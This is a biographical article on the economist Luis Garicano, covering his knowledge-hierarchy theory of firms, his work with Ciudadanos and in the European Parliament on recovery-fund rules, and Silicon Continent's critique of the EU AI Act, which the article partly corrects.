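# Luis Garicano: economist, Member of the European Parliament and writer on AI

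## Chicago, the LSE and the theory of firms as knowledge hierarchies

Luis Garicano (born 1967) is a Spanish economist who studies how firms organise knowledge. He took his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1998 and stayed on to teach there, moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2008, and joined IE Business School in Madrid in 2017. From 2019 to 2022 he represented the Spanish liberal party Ciudadanos in the European Parliament, and in 2023 he returned to the LSE. In 2024 he and Pieter Garicano started Silicon Continent, a newsletter on technology, growth and Europe. In 2026 he and two co-authors published *Messy Jobs*, a book on AI and work, and he became executive director of the Rhine Group, whose founders include the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi.

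Garicano's academic reputation rests on a theory he began developing in his dissertation. In it, firms have hierarchies to reduce how much their workers need to learn. Most people learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to a few who know more. He later applied the theory to AI.

### Education and academic posts

Garicano grew up in Valladolid at a time of mass unemployment in Spain. He said in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in December 2025 that this was why he studied economics. He took degrees in economics (1990) and law (1991) at the city's university. He remembers most of the teaching as mediocre, except for a course on the history of economic thought that restated Ricardo and Marx in terms of supply and demand. He completed a master's degree at the College of Europe in Bruges in 1992, then spent a year at the European Commission's statistical office, where he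 worked on making national consumer price indexes comparable. The job bored him, and he applied to Chicago with a proposal on central bank independence that he now says he is not proud of.

His main supervisor at Chicago was Sherwin Rosen, a labour economist. He worked as a teaching and research assistant for Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, two leading figures in the theory of human capital, which treats education and training as investments. Rosen and Becker taught him price theory, the Chicago habit of reasoning about any choice through costs, prices and substitutes. He told Hoover that it is "still the most important thing I learned in economics".

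Garicano drew in particular on Rosen's 1981 paper on superstars. Rosen argued that pay concentrates at the very top of a market when many customers can consume the same performance at once, as with a recording, and lesser performers are poor substitutes for the best one. As Garicano put it, seven ordinary musicians do not add up to Taylor Swift. He thinks the argument still holds, and gave the example of a top engineer whose work changes an AI system that everybody uses.

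After his doctorate, Garicano worked briefly for the consultancy McKinsey and then joined Chicago's business school, now called Booth, as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2006, and in 2007 he won the Banco Herrero Foundation's prize for the best Spanish economist under 40. Accounts differ on whether he left for the LSE in 2007 or 2008. The later date fits the record better, because *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2007), dated October 2007, still listed him as a professor at Chicago. At the LSE he was a professor in both the management and economics departments and headed the managerial economics and strategy group, according to his LSE staff profile, *Professor Luis Garicano*.

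In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II came to the LSE to open a new building, and Garicano gave her a presentation on the financial crisis. She asked him why nobody had seen it coming. People have used the question to criticize economists ever since, and they still associate it with him. The crisis also led him to start writing for the public about the Spanish economy, which led him into politics.

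Garicano was already Ciudadanos's head of economic policy when IE Business School announced in 2017 that he would join its faculty that September. He was to run its new Center for the Digital Economy, with the future of work as one of its two subjects. He held the IE post until he was elected to the European Parliament in 2019.

### How a knowledge hierarchy works

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Garicano treated production as a series of problems that nobody could learn to solve in full without a lot of study. When it is obvious who can solve a problem, people can specialise without a hierarchy, as when a householder with an electrical fault calls an electrician. But a worker who is stuck often doesn't know who can help. Garicano showed that when it is difficult to match problems to the people who can solve them, a knowledge hierarchy is a natural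 arrangement. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialised problem solvers.

The original model allows for many layers and lets a firm leave some problems unsolved. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) present a simpler version, with two layers and no unsolved problems, in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, which *Management Science* published in 2014. This version has three ingredients.

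- Problems differ in frequency. Line them up from the commonest, at 0, to the rarest, at 1, and let F(z) be the share of all problems that arise between 0 and z.
- Learning is costly. A person who learns everything up to z pays az, so full knowledge costs a.
- Asking takes a manager's time. Each question uses up h of it, and a manager who is answering questions produces nothing else.

Workers should learn to solve the common problems and managers the rare ones. If a worker had learned to solve a rare problem and the manager a common one, they could swap problems. Learning would take as much effort as before, and the worker would have fewer questions to ask.

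The span of control, meaning the number of workers one manager can serve, follows from the manager's time. A worker who has learned everything up to z solves a share F(z) of what comes up and asks about the remaining 1 − F(z). Those questions take h(1 − F(z)) of a manager's time. A manager with one unit of time can therefore serve n workers, where

n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z))).

If 100 workers each meet one problem a day and solve 80% of them, they pass 20 on to managers. If each question takes a quarter of a manager's day (h = 0.25), the firm needs five managers, each with a span of 20 workers.

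To measure the firm's gain, suppose problems are spread evenly along the line, so that solving 80% of them requires learning 80% of the material. A solved problem is worth 1, and learning all the material costs 0.5 per person. Training the workers then costs 100 × 0.4 = 40, and training the five managers, who learn everything, costs 2.5. Output is 100, which leaves 57.5 for 105 people, or about 0.55 each. If everyone had learned everything, each person would have produced 1 and spent 0.5 on learning, for a net 0.50.

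If a telephone or e-mail halves h to 0.125, the 20 questions take 2.5 managers' days and the span doubles to 40. The span doubles only if the workers know exactly what they knew before, but a firm whose managers are easier to reach has a reason to train its workers less.

How much less depends on a comparison of costs. Teaching a worker one more problem costs a. It saves h × f(z) of a manager's time, where f(z) is the frequency of that problem, and a unit of a manager's time costs the firm the manager's wage w plus the manager's own training. Workers should go on learning until the two sides are equal:

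a = h × f(z) × (a + w).

If all problems were equally frequent, there would be no such point, and the firm in the example would do best to teach its workers nothing. At h = 0.25, 25 managers could answer all 100 questions, for a net output of 0.70 per head. Training workers part of the way makes sense because some problems are more common than others.

Suppose frequency falls in a straight line, with f(z) = 2(1 − z), and z is chosen to maximize net output per head. At h = 0.5, workers solve about 80% of problems and the span is roughly 10. At h = 0.25, they solve only 31% and the span drops to about 6, while net output per head rises from 0.61 to 0.71. The span drops because workers ask more than three times as many questions, though each takes half as long. With other numbers the span could widen, so Bloom and colleagues call the effect of easier communication on the span ambiguous, but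 in either case workers learn less and decide less.

A fall in a, the cost of information, has the opposite effect. If it falls for everybody, the left side of the condition shrinks by more than the right side, because the manager's wage has not changed. Workers then learn more and ask their managers less, so each manager supervises more workers.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with an ambassador and a nurse. A century ago an ambassador in a distant capital could decide on war and peace, because asking home took too long. Faster communication moved those decisions to the foreign ministry. But a nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat complaints that used to need a doctor.

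### Differences in ability and pay

In Garicano's 2000 model, what people know depends on the job they do. He and the economist Esteban Rossi-Hansberg then let people differ in ability from the start, challenging the standard way of studying wage inequality. In *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, a short forerunner of the full model, they criticised work on the subject since a 1992 paper by Lawrence Katz and Garicano's teacher Kevin Murphy for taking the organisation of production as fixed.

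In the full model, set out in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), people of differing skill choose how much to learn and whom to work with, and wages adjust until the matches are stable. Able managers end up with able workers. Under the span formula, with h = 0.25, a manager can serve 20 workers if they solve 80% of problems and 40 if they solve 90%. That extra reach is worth more when the manager knows more. In the Hoover Institution interview, Garicano gave the example of a very good professor, who needs a very good teaching assistant to keep the easy questions away.

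This sorting makes pay rise faster than ability, because better managers know more and also apply their knowledge through larger or stronger teams. The effect is similar to the one Rosen described for superstars, except that a manager's time is limited, whereas a recording can sell any number of copies. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg found larger differences in knowledge and wages than in a world where everyone works alone, with low-skilled workers learning and earning relatively less.

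The two kinds of technology also have opposite effects on wages. Easier access to information raises the return to knowledge at every level, because everyone uses more of it. Easier communication makes a worker's own knowledge matter less and that of the person answering their questions matter more. A study that groups computers and networks together as "IT" could therefore find almost any effect on inequality, or none.

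### Evidence from factories and police departments

Testing the theory requires technologies that lower one of the two costs and leave the other mostly unchanged. For manufacturing, Bloom and colleagues chose three. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's data on orders, stocks and finances into one system, which should help a plant manager decide without asking headquarters. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) should do the same for workers on the factory floor. Intranets, which the researchers measured by the presence of leased data lines between sites, should make it easier to ask. ERP could arguably belong in either group, so the researchers had questions about it added to a survey of IT managers in Germany and Poland. On a five-point scale, the managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that ERP supplied top management with better information,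 and 2.8 to the statement that it sped up communication from the top.

The data on organisation came from telephone interviews with plant managers in the summer of 2006. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The managers said how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also said whether workers set their own pace and divided their own tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. Matching the answers to a commercial database on technology left about 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The estimates below allow for industry, country, size, education and computers per employee.

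| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | +0.19 standard deviations | not estimated | not estimated |
| CAD/CAM | not estimated | +10 percentage points | about +28% |
| Intranet | −0.19 standard deviations | −4 points (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |

The opposite signs in the first column are the best evidence for the theory, because rival theories do not predict them. ERP and intranets should both give plant managers more freedom if technology matters mainly because it helps units coordinate, and less if it matters because it lets headquarters see more. Automation does not explain the results well either, since it should reduce how much workers on the floor decide, but CAD/CAM was associated with more worker control.

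The results for workers are weaker. Only about 3% of the sample, or about 18 firms, had CAD/CAM, and workers controlled both pace and tasks in fewer than 8% of firms. The effects on plant managers are also modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if a further 20% of firms adopted ERP, average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. They regard this as substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% increase in the share of employees with degrees.

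These comparisons also do not establish causation, since a firm that already trusts its plant managers may be readier to buy them ERP. To test for causation, the authors used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP began. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and distance should not otherwise affect how a firm delegates. The estimated effect of ERP was about ten times as large as before. But the estimate rests on 161 firms, and distance predicts ERP use only weakly (a t-statistic of about 2.3, where a common rule of thumb requires more than 3). A similar test for intranets used national differences in the price of leased lines, which predict intranet use even more weakly. Both tests support the direction of the effects but provide little evidence of their size.

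The police study follows organisations over time, which the factory study could not. Garicano and Heaton combined a recurring survey of American police departments from 1987 to 2003 with FBI crime figures. About 8,600 agencies appear at least once, and more than 1,800 appear in four or more survey years. They scored each department by how many of nine tasks, such as dispatch or records of stolen property, it did by computer. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.64 over the period.

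Within the same department, going from no computerised tasks to all nine was associated with about 8% more staff, 200 more hours of training for recruits and a rise of 7 percentage points in the share of technical support staff. Clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that lead to an arrest, did not improve. Reported crime rose slightly, partly because record-keeping improved. Departments that used computers for their records logged about 10% more offences, but not more homicides or car thefts, which people nearly always report anyway. Adjusting for this brought the estimated effect of computers on crime close to zero but did not show a decrease in crime.

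Police departments did better when they combined computers with other practices. Compstat, which the New York Police Department introduced in 1994, combined crime mapping with command by district and regular meetings that held commanders accountable for crime figures. Garicano and Heaton counted a department as a Compstat user if it combined five practices: computerised crime analysis, problem-solving methods, feedback on results, deployment by area and hiring better-educated officers. These departments had clearance rates 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of about 22%, and lower crime rates. None of the five practices had a comparable effect on its own.

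This part of the study compares departments with each other because the survey did not ask about most of these practices before 1997. The authors acknowledge that well-run departments may both adopt Compstat and solve more crimes, which would make the 2.2-point estimate too high. The survey answers were also erratic. For example, Little Rock police reported using one problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003 but not in 2000.

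The police data are thin evidence on the hierarchy model itself. They do not record who decides what, and they capture layers of rank only through three pay grades, which showed no clear change with computerisation. They do support a broader claim, that technology brings benefits when an organisation changes the way it works. *Do Computers Help Police Fight Crime?* (Garicano and Heaton, 2008), a summary for general readers, stated as a finding that computers make policing more effective, but only if departments reorganise around them. The evidence that computers alone did not improve clearance rates is solid. The evidence that they help when departments reorganise is better described as "suggestive", the word used in the technical paper.

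## From economic commentary to Ciudadanos and the European Parliament

Garicano was at the LSE when the 2008 financial crisis reached Spain. Construction collapsed, unemployment passed 20%, and from 2010 investors began to doubt that several euro-area governments could repay their debts. In 2009 he and other economists, including Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Tano Santos of Columbia, started a blog about what had gone wrong, called Nada es Gratis ("Nothing Is Free") after the saying that there is no free lunch. Garicano used it to argue for changes to Spain's labour market, pensions and health system. In 2011 six of the bloggers published a book of the same name.

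He still recommends such side projects to economists. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that a blog post can make the International Monetary Fund rethink its view of a country, which may matter more than a long paper with 35 citations.

His own book on the crisis, *El dilema de España* (2014), became a bestseller. It argued that Spain had to choose whether to become the Denmark or the Venezuela of southern Europe, and it proposed reforms to education and public institutions. In an interview with Gascón (2025), *La inteligencia artificial es un cambio que tenemos que abrazar*, Garicano explained that Denmark stood for strong institutions, a strong welfare state and a flexible market, and Venezuela for a banana republic. By then he thought Spain was heading towards becoming a banana republic.

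The crisis also led him to a proposal for the whole euro area. Banks held large amounts of their own governments' bonds, so when investors lost faith in a government, its banks lost money too. The government then had to rescue the banks, which added to its debts and worried investors further. Garicano and eight other economists, among them Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton, called this a "diabolic loop" in a 2016 paper.

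Their remedy was the European Safe Bond. A financial institution would buy bonds from governments across the euro area and sell two kinds of claim on the pool, a safe bond and a junior bond that took the first losses. If the junior bonds made up 30% of the claims, holders of the safe bonds would lose nothing until the pool had lost 30% of its value. Banks that held safe bonds would therefore depend much less on their own government's credit.

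No country would have to guarantee another's debts, an advantage Garicano stresses in his list of policy papers. Critics doubted that anyone would buy the junior bonds in a crisis. According to Garicano's own biography, the idea was "later taken up as legislation by the European Commission". The Commission proposed a law in 2018, but the member states never adopted it.

### The Ciudadanos programme

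On 8 February 2015 Garicano announced that he was joining Ciudadanos, a party that was founded in Catalonia to oppose Catalan nationalism and was expanding across Spain. He told Hoover that *El dilema de España* had brought him into politics, because the party then asked him to write its economic programme. He presented the programme's main ideas in *Recuperar el futuro* (2015), a book of twelve proposals that he wrote with Toni Roldán, a protégé from the LSE who became the party's economic spokesman in the Spanish Congress.

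The best known of these ideas was a single employment contract. About a quarter of Spanish employees had temporary contracts, with far less legal protection than permanent staff. After three years' service, a firm owed about 36 days' pay to a temporary worker it let go and 99 days' pay to a permanent employee it dismissed unfairly. Many firms therefore replaced temporary workers just before they would have had to make them permanent. Ciudadanos wanted to give all new employees one open-ended contract, with severance pay that started low and rose with each year of service, so that firms would have less reason to replace workers they wanted to keep.

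Trade unions objected that everyone would start with the weak protection of a temporary worker. The objection is serious, because a firm that wanted high turnover could still dismiss people cheaply in their first years. If severance pay rises slowly with length of service, long-serving staff lose protection they used to have, but if it rises quickly, firms again have a reason to dismiss people early.

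The programme's other main proposal was a state wage supplement for low earners, similar to the earned income tax credit in the United States. The state would phase out the supplement as earnings rose. People without a job would not receive it, so taking even badly paid work would leave them better off.

The main objection is that employers could keep part of the money by paying lower wages. Suppose the state gives €1,000 a year to a worker who earns €9,000. If the employer can now fill the job for €8,500, the worker gains only €500 and the employer gains the other €500. A minimum wage limits such cuts, but only in jobs that already pay close to the minimum.

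Ciudadanos had a chance to bargain for these ideas after the election of December 2015, which left no party with a majority. It signed an agreement with the Socialists under Pedro Sánchez in February 2016 and, after a second election, one with the conservative People's Party in August. Garicano was on the negotiating team both times. Both agreements included a form of wage supplement and reduced the number of contract types, but neither included a true single contract. Congress rejected Sánchez as prime minister in March, and the conservative Mariano Rajoy took the post in October after the Socialists abstained. Spain did not introduce either measure as Garicano had designed it.

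By 2019 Ciudadanos was divided over whether to deal with Sánchez again. Ciudadanos and the Socialists together held a majority of seats after the April election, but the Ciudadanos leader, Albert Rivera, refused to negotiate. Ciudadanos was also forming regional and local governments with the People's Party, relying on votes from the far-right party Vox. Roldán resigned on 24 June, asking how Ciudadanos could end the clash between reds and blues "if we ourselves turn into blues".

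Garicano, who had just won a seat in the European Parliament, stayed. In the party's executive he argued for letting Sánchez take office on certain conditions, but a large majority sided with Rivera. In the repeat election that November, Ciudadanos fell from 57 seats to 10, and Rivera resigned. The result fits Garicano's warnings, but a deal might not have saved the party, since many of its voters moved to the right.

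### The pandemic recovery fund

Garicano led the Ciudadanos list in the European election of May 2019. In Parliament he became a vice-president of Renew Europe, the centrist and liberal group, and its coordinator on the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee. Less than a year later the pandemic shut down much of Europe's economy, and he made two proposals for a common response.

The first was a European scheme to support the wages of people whose hours had been cut, similar to Germany's *Kurzarbeit*. In April 2020 the Commission announced SURE, a programme of up to €100 billion in loans to governments for this purpose. Garicano welcomed it as exactly what his group had been calling for, in a statement published by the ALDE Party, a European alliance of liberal parties. However, the Commission had a similar idea of its own before the pandemic, as its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised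 in 2019 to create a European scheme to back up national unemployment insurance.

The second proposal was a European Reconstruction Fund, which Garicano set out in an article with Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister who also sat with Renew. According to a summary by the ALDE Party, they opposed pooling member states' debts and wanted the EU itself to borrow. The Commission would issue "EU Consols", perpetual bonds that pay interest but have no repayment date. At 1% interest, for example, €1 trillion would cost €10 billion a year. The Commission would run the fund and answer only to the European Parliament. In a column of 5 May 2020, *Towards a European Reconstruction Fund*, Garicano put the package at €1 trillion and examined the legal and financial obstacles.

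The dates suggest that this plan played a smaller role than in biographical accounts, which often state that the EU later adopted it. Spain's government had proposed a fund financed by perpetual debt in April, and Garicano wrote in his column that the idea of perpetual bonds was already gaining ground. As Motta and Peitz noted, EU leaders agreed in principle on 23 April to create a recovery fund of more than €1 trillion, almost two weeks before his column appeared. Other economists did notice his work. For example, an article on VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, cited him on giving the EU a new source of revenue.

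The political breakthrough came on 18 May, when Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron proposed a €500 billion fund. The *Financial Times* opinion piece *The EU recovery fund is a historic step, almost* (2020) pointed out that Merkel had broken two rules of German policy by backing common borrowing and transfers beyond the existing EU budget. In July, EU leaders agreed on Next Generation EU, with €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans.

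Garicano was one of several early advocates of EU borrowing. As in his plan, the Commission would borrow on behalf of the EU, but the fund was smaller and used ordinary bonds that the EU must repay by 2058. Most of the money went to national governments for plans they drew up themselves, whereas Garicano had wanted "genuine European spending". The governments also kept control, because they sit in the Council, which approves each plan.

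Garicano gives ideas a limited role in explaining the agreement. He told Gascón that Europe had not learned from the austerity of the euro crisis. In his view, countries shared the burden in 2020 because the pandemic had hit all of them, whereas the euro crisis had hit only some. If only a few countries had a debt crisis today, he expects that the others would react as they did in the euro crisis. But he also told Hoover that he had real influence during the pandemic, because politicians who normally ignore economists need ideas in a crisis. The two views are compatible, since a shared shock can make governments willing to act while leaving them unsure what to do.

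### The law on the Recovery and Resilience Facility

The largest part of the package was the Recovery and Resilience Facility, worth €672.5 billion. Garicano's main concern was how governments would spend it. On 5 June 2020 he spoke to the reconstruction committee of the Spanish Congress. His slides, *Europa no es un Cajero automático* (2020) ("Europe Is Not a Cash Machine"), showed that Spain could expect about €61.6 billion in grants and €55.2 billion in loans under the Commission's proposal. He presented the money as a way to carry out long-term reforms.

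He then worked on the law itself as a shadow rapporteur. A shadow rapporteur normally negotiates for a political group that does not hold the lead role, but two committees shared this bill and Renew had people in both positions. Karaboytcheva (2021), in *Recovery and Resilience Facility*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, listed four rapporteurs, including Dragoș Pîslaru, a Romanian member of Renew, and ten shadow rapporteurs, including Garicano. The European Parliament's *Recovery and Resilience Facility*, a summary of the committees' report, named Pîslaru among its authors. This confirms that Garicano contributed to the law, as he has said, but he did not lead the work on it, even for his own group.

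Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists 63 amendments under Garicano's name from September 2020 in *Activities of Luis GARICANO related to 2020/0104(COD)*. Members often sign amendments together, and some of the 63 are competing versions of the same clause, so he probably did not draft them all. Most would have made the money harder to get or easier to trace. The Commission's draft already paid governments in instalments as they met agreed milestones and targets. Garicano wanted each country to be paid in proportion to how much of its plan it had completed.

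The table compares five of his amendments with *Regulation (EU) 2021/241* (2021), which Parliament approved in February 2021.

| Amendment | Final law |
|---|---|
| The fund may not pay for recurring national spending | The same rule, with exceptions |
| A country may not undo earlier reforms that followed EU guidance | A country may not undo milestones it has met under its plan |
| Each B grade for a plan takes 5% off the country's maximum grant | No such penalty |
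| The Commission invites bids for projects that involve at least two countries | No such programme |
| A public scoreboard tracks progress, and Parliament can question those in charge | Both |

The rule on recurring spending was meant to stop governments from using the fund for bills they would have paid anyway, such as regular salaries. The final version, as quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)408*, allows exceptions "in duly justified cases", so governments can still argue for using the fund this way.

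The second amendment was weakened more. Garicano wanted the Commission to check, before each payment, that a country had not repealed earlier reforms in a way that defeated the purpose of EU recommendations. These were reforms under the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. The clause could have mattered in Spain, where the governing coalition had promised to repeal the labour reform of 2012. The law protects only measures that a country has already counted towards its milestones and targets under the fund, as the European Commission's *Reversal of Milestones and Targets under the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023) explains.

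The 5% penalty would have cost Spain about €3 billion for each B, based on the €61.6 billion in grants that Garicano expected the country to receive. Under the final law, a plan that passes the assessment can receive the full amount. The proposal for cross-border projects came closest to his original idea of European spending. The Commission would have paid up to half the cost of each project, with a limit of €5 billion. This proposal was not adopted, and the facility remained a way to finance national plans.

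The scoreboard and the hearings became law, but it is hard to say how much Garicano contributed to that. The rapporteurs negotiated the final text with the Council, and several governments, including the Dutch, also wanted strict controls. Garicano's part in the debate over conditions is documented, and the final law was generally weaker than he wanted.

### Carbon, banks and Russian energy

Garicano also worked on a carbon border levy, a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in making them. It is meant to stop European firms that pay for their emissions from losing business to foreign competitors that do not. He wrote a paper presenting Parliament's 2021 proposal for the levy, which was led by Yannick Jadot, a French Green member. In another paper, with María Fayos, Garicano treated the levy as a step towards a "climate club" of countries with similar policies. The EU adopted the levy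 in 2023, after he had left Parliament.

He supported carbon prices but came to dislike much of the EU's other climate legislation. He told Gascón that prices let people and firms decide how to cut emissions, but the EU had added rules for every production process. He told Hoover that Parliament had backed an end to new combustion-engine cars by 2035 without a proper analysis of the costs. He said politicians were promising that the green transition would create jobs at no cost, which he called the opposite of his blog's title.

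In a November 2020 paper, he returned to the link between banks and governments. He proposed rules to make banks spread their government bonds across countries, and a stronger role for the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with large failing banks. When he left, governments had still not agreed on common deposit insurance, the main missing part of the banking union. In *Crisis Cycle* (2025), written with the economists John Cochrane and Klaus Masuch, he blamed this kind of delay partly on the European Central Bank, arguing that its bond purchases made borrowing cheap and so reduced the pressure on governments to complete the reforms.

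After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Garicano called for Europe to stop buying Russian oil and gas. The EU banned Russian coal that April and most seaborne oil in June, but did not ban Russian gas while he was in office. Many politicians and economists were calling for an embargo, so his influence on the decisions is hard to separate from theirs. He named the pandemic and the sanctions as times when he felt useful.

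### Departure and the AI Act

Garicano left Parliament on 1 September 2022, less than two years before the end of his term. Eva-Maria Poptcheva took his seat, and Adrián Vázquez became head of the Ciudadanos delegation, according to the ALDE Party's *Meet the new leader of the Ciudadanos delegation in the European Parliament* (2022). Garicano's biography describes the move as a return to academia after "a stint in politics" and gives no other reason. He spent the next academic year as a visiting professor at Columbia and Chicago, according to his profile at CEPR, a network of economists. Ciudadanos was in steep decline when he left, having lost all its seats in the Andalusian parliament that June.

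The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems by level of risk, in April 2021, 16 months before Garicano left office. There is no record that Garicano, who oversaw economic affairs for Renew, worked on it.

The internal market and civil liberties committees were responsible for the AI bill, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Garicano worked mainly on the economic committee, but two other members of his group, Renew, worked closely on the bill. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian, was one of the two rapporteurs, alongside Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist. Svenja Hahn, a German, was a shadow rapporteur and put her name to 363 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

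Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, according to Parltrack, more than nine months after Garicano left. He told Hoover that the Act came "happily after I left" and that he was not responsible for it. But members had already begun to propose amendments in the summer of 2022, while he was still a vice-president of Renew.

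## Silicon Continent, the EU AI Act and the Rhine Group

Garicano took leave from IE Business School to spend a year visiting Columbia and Chicago, then joined the LSE's School of Public Policy in August 2023. In the LSE's announcement, the school's dean, Andrés Velasco, a former finance minister of Chile, praised his mix of research and policy-making experience.

In a 2025 podcast with Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, Garicano said one of his courses covers what politics had taught him and economics had not. Students take a real problem, such as the water shortages in Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras. They work out the economics, then who would oppose a solution, how to defend it in public and how to carry it out. He requires them to use AI. Students in his first-year microeconomics course write the exam by hand, because he thinks nobody can use the tools well without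 knowing the basic economic models.

He also researched the European Parliament. Over six months, he collected 46,000 speeches and had ChatGPT classify them, to show that members talk about climate policy as if it involved no trade-offs. In early 2026 he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had repeated the whole analysis for speeches about AI in six to ten hours.

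### The newsletter

Luis and Pieter Garicano started the newsletter Silicon Continent soon after Mario Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report at the European Commission's request. The newsletter's "about" page opens with a passage from the report in which Draghi attributes most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States to the technology sector. The Garicanos want to understand why the EU is falling behind the United States and Asia in AI, innovation and growth, and to offer solutions, a task they call "much harder". The idea for the newsletter came from their conversations when Pieter was in Washington and Luis in London.

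The same page discloses two outside ties. Pieter received a grant for the newsletter from Emergent Ventures, a programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia. He is also managing editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine owned by the payments company Stripe, and has promised not to write about payments or Stripe's other business. The Stripe tie became more relevant in 2026, when Luis began to run the Rhine Group, which Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison co-chairs.

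### Pieter Garicano's case against the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Pieter Garicano called for the Act's repeal in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* (October 2024). Luis promoted the post but did not write it. There is no record of him playing a part in the Act as a member of Parliament.

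Pieter's main example is a start-up that has built an AI tutor. Education is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with recruitment, law enforcement and essential public services. He counts 14 things the company must do before it can sell the tutor in the EU, including setting up a risk management system, documenting the technology, logging events automatically, providing for human oversight and keeping records for ten years. Mistakes could cost it €15 million or 3% of its revenue, whichever is higher.

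Garicano objects most to the effect on competition. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A cost of €200,000, for example, would be 40% of revenue for a firm that earns €500,000 a year, but 0.2% for one that earns €100 million.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Pieter pointed out that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had already passed that threshold without causing a disaster.

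He also argued that enforcement would divide the single market that the Act was meant to unite. Each of the 27 member states needs at least one authority to supervise the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems. With the EU's own AI Office, that makes at least 55. All need staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The EU was already struggling to find such people for Brussels, and he doubted that a small German state like Mecklenburg-Vorpommern would do better.

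Several of these details about the Act are wrong or incomplete. A company that makes an AI tutor can assess its own compliance and does not need an outside body or a certificate. Only companies based outside the EU need an authorised representative there. The school, not the start-up, must carry out the fundamental rights assessment, and only if it is a public body or provides a public service. For small firms the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with €500,000 in revenue would risk a fine of up to €15,000, not €15 million.

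The figure of 55 authorities also needs qualifying, because a country may give both tasks to one body, and a company that meets the requirements can sell throughout the EU without applying in each country. But national authorities could interpret the same rule differently, and the shortage of experts is a problem however many bodies there are. Most of the 14 duties do fall on the start-up, so the argument about fixed costs still holds.

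### Does an AI bank teller need two human monitors?

Pieter begins his post by claiming that an AI bank teller "needs two humans to monitor it". Further down, he limits this claim to tellers that use real-time biometric information, such as a live scan of a customer's face. He then quotes a clause that bars a bank from acting on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it.

That clause, Article 14(5), applies only to remote biometric identification. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It expressly excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

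Most AI tellers would therefore not need two humans. A teller that answers questions and moves money between accounts does not use biometrics to identify anyone. If a customer looks into a camera to prove that an account is theirs, the system is confirming a claimed identity, which the Act excludes from the rule. The rule would apply if the branch had cameras that recognised people as they walked in. Two employees would then have to confirm a match before the bank acted on it, but they would not have to supervise the teller's other work. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and the check should not cause unnecessary delay.

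An AI teller that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk for a different reason, because the Act lists credit scoring. The Act would require human oversight but not a second person. Pieter's opening claim is wrong about ordinary AI tellers, and his narrower version still confuses checking an identification with supervising a machine.

### Luis Garicano on why the Act survives

In Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* (2025), Luis returned to the AI tutor. An American entrepreneur had told him in Palo Alto that he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. This overstates the law, since the Act permits high-risk systems that meet its requirements. Luis lists those requirements correctly, and adds that the Act bans the use of AI to detect pupils' emotions, so a tutor could not respond to their frustration. The Commission's guidelines limit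 the ban to systems that rely on biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a tutor could still detect from a pupil's written answers that they were stuck.

He also argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, would require human review at every step of automated teaching. The right he cited covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it would probably apply to refusing a pupil a school place but not to choosing the next algebra exercise.

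The post is more original on how the Act came about and why nobody repeals it. Luis draws on an interview that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a week before the national governments were due to settle their position on the bill. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. With elections due in 2024, legislators added rules on general-purpose models to a nearly finished bill instead of drafting a separate law. Luis accepts that these events do not explain the high-risk rules or the number of authorities, which were in the bill before ChatGPT.

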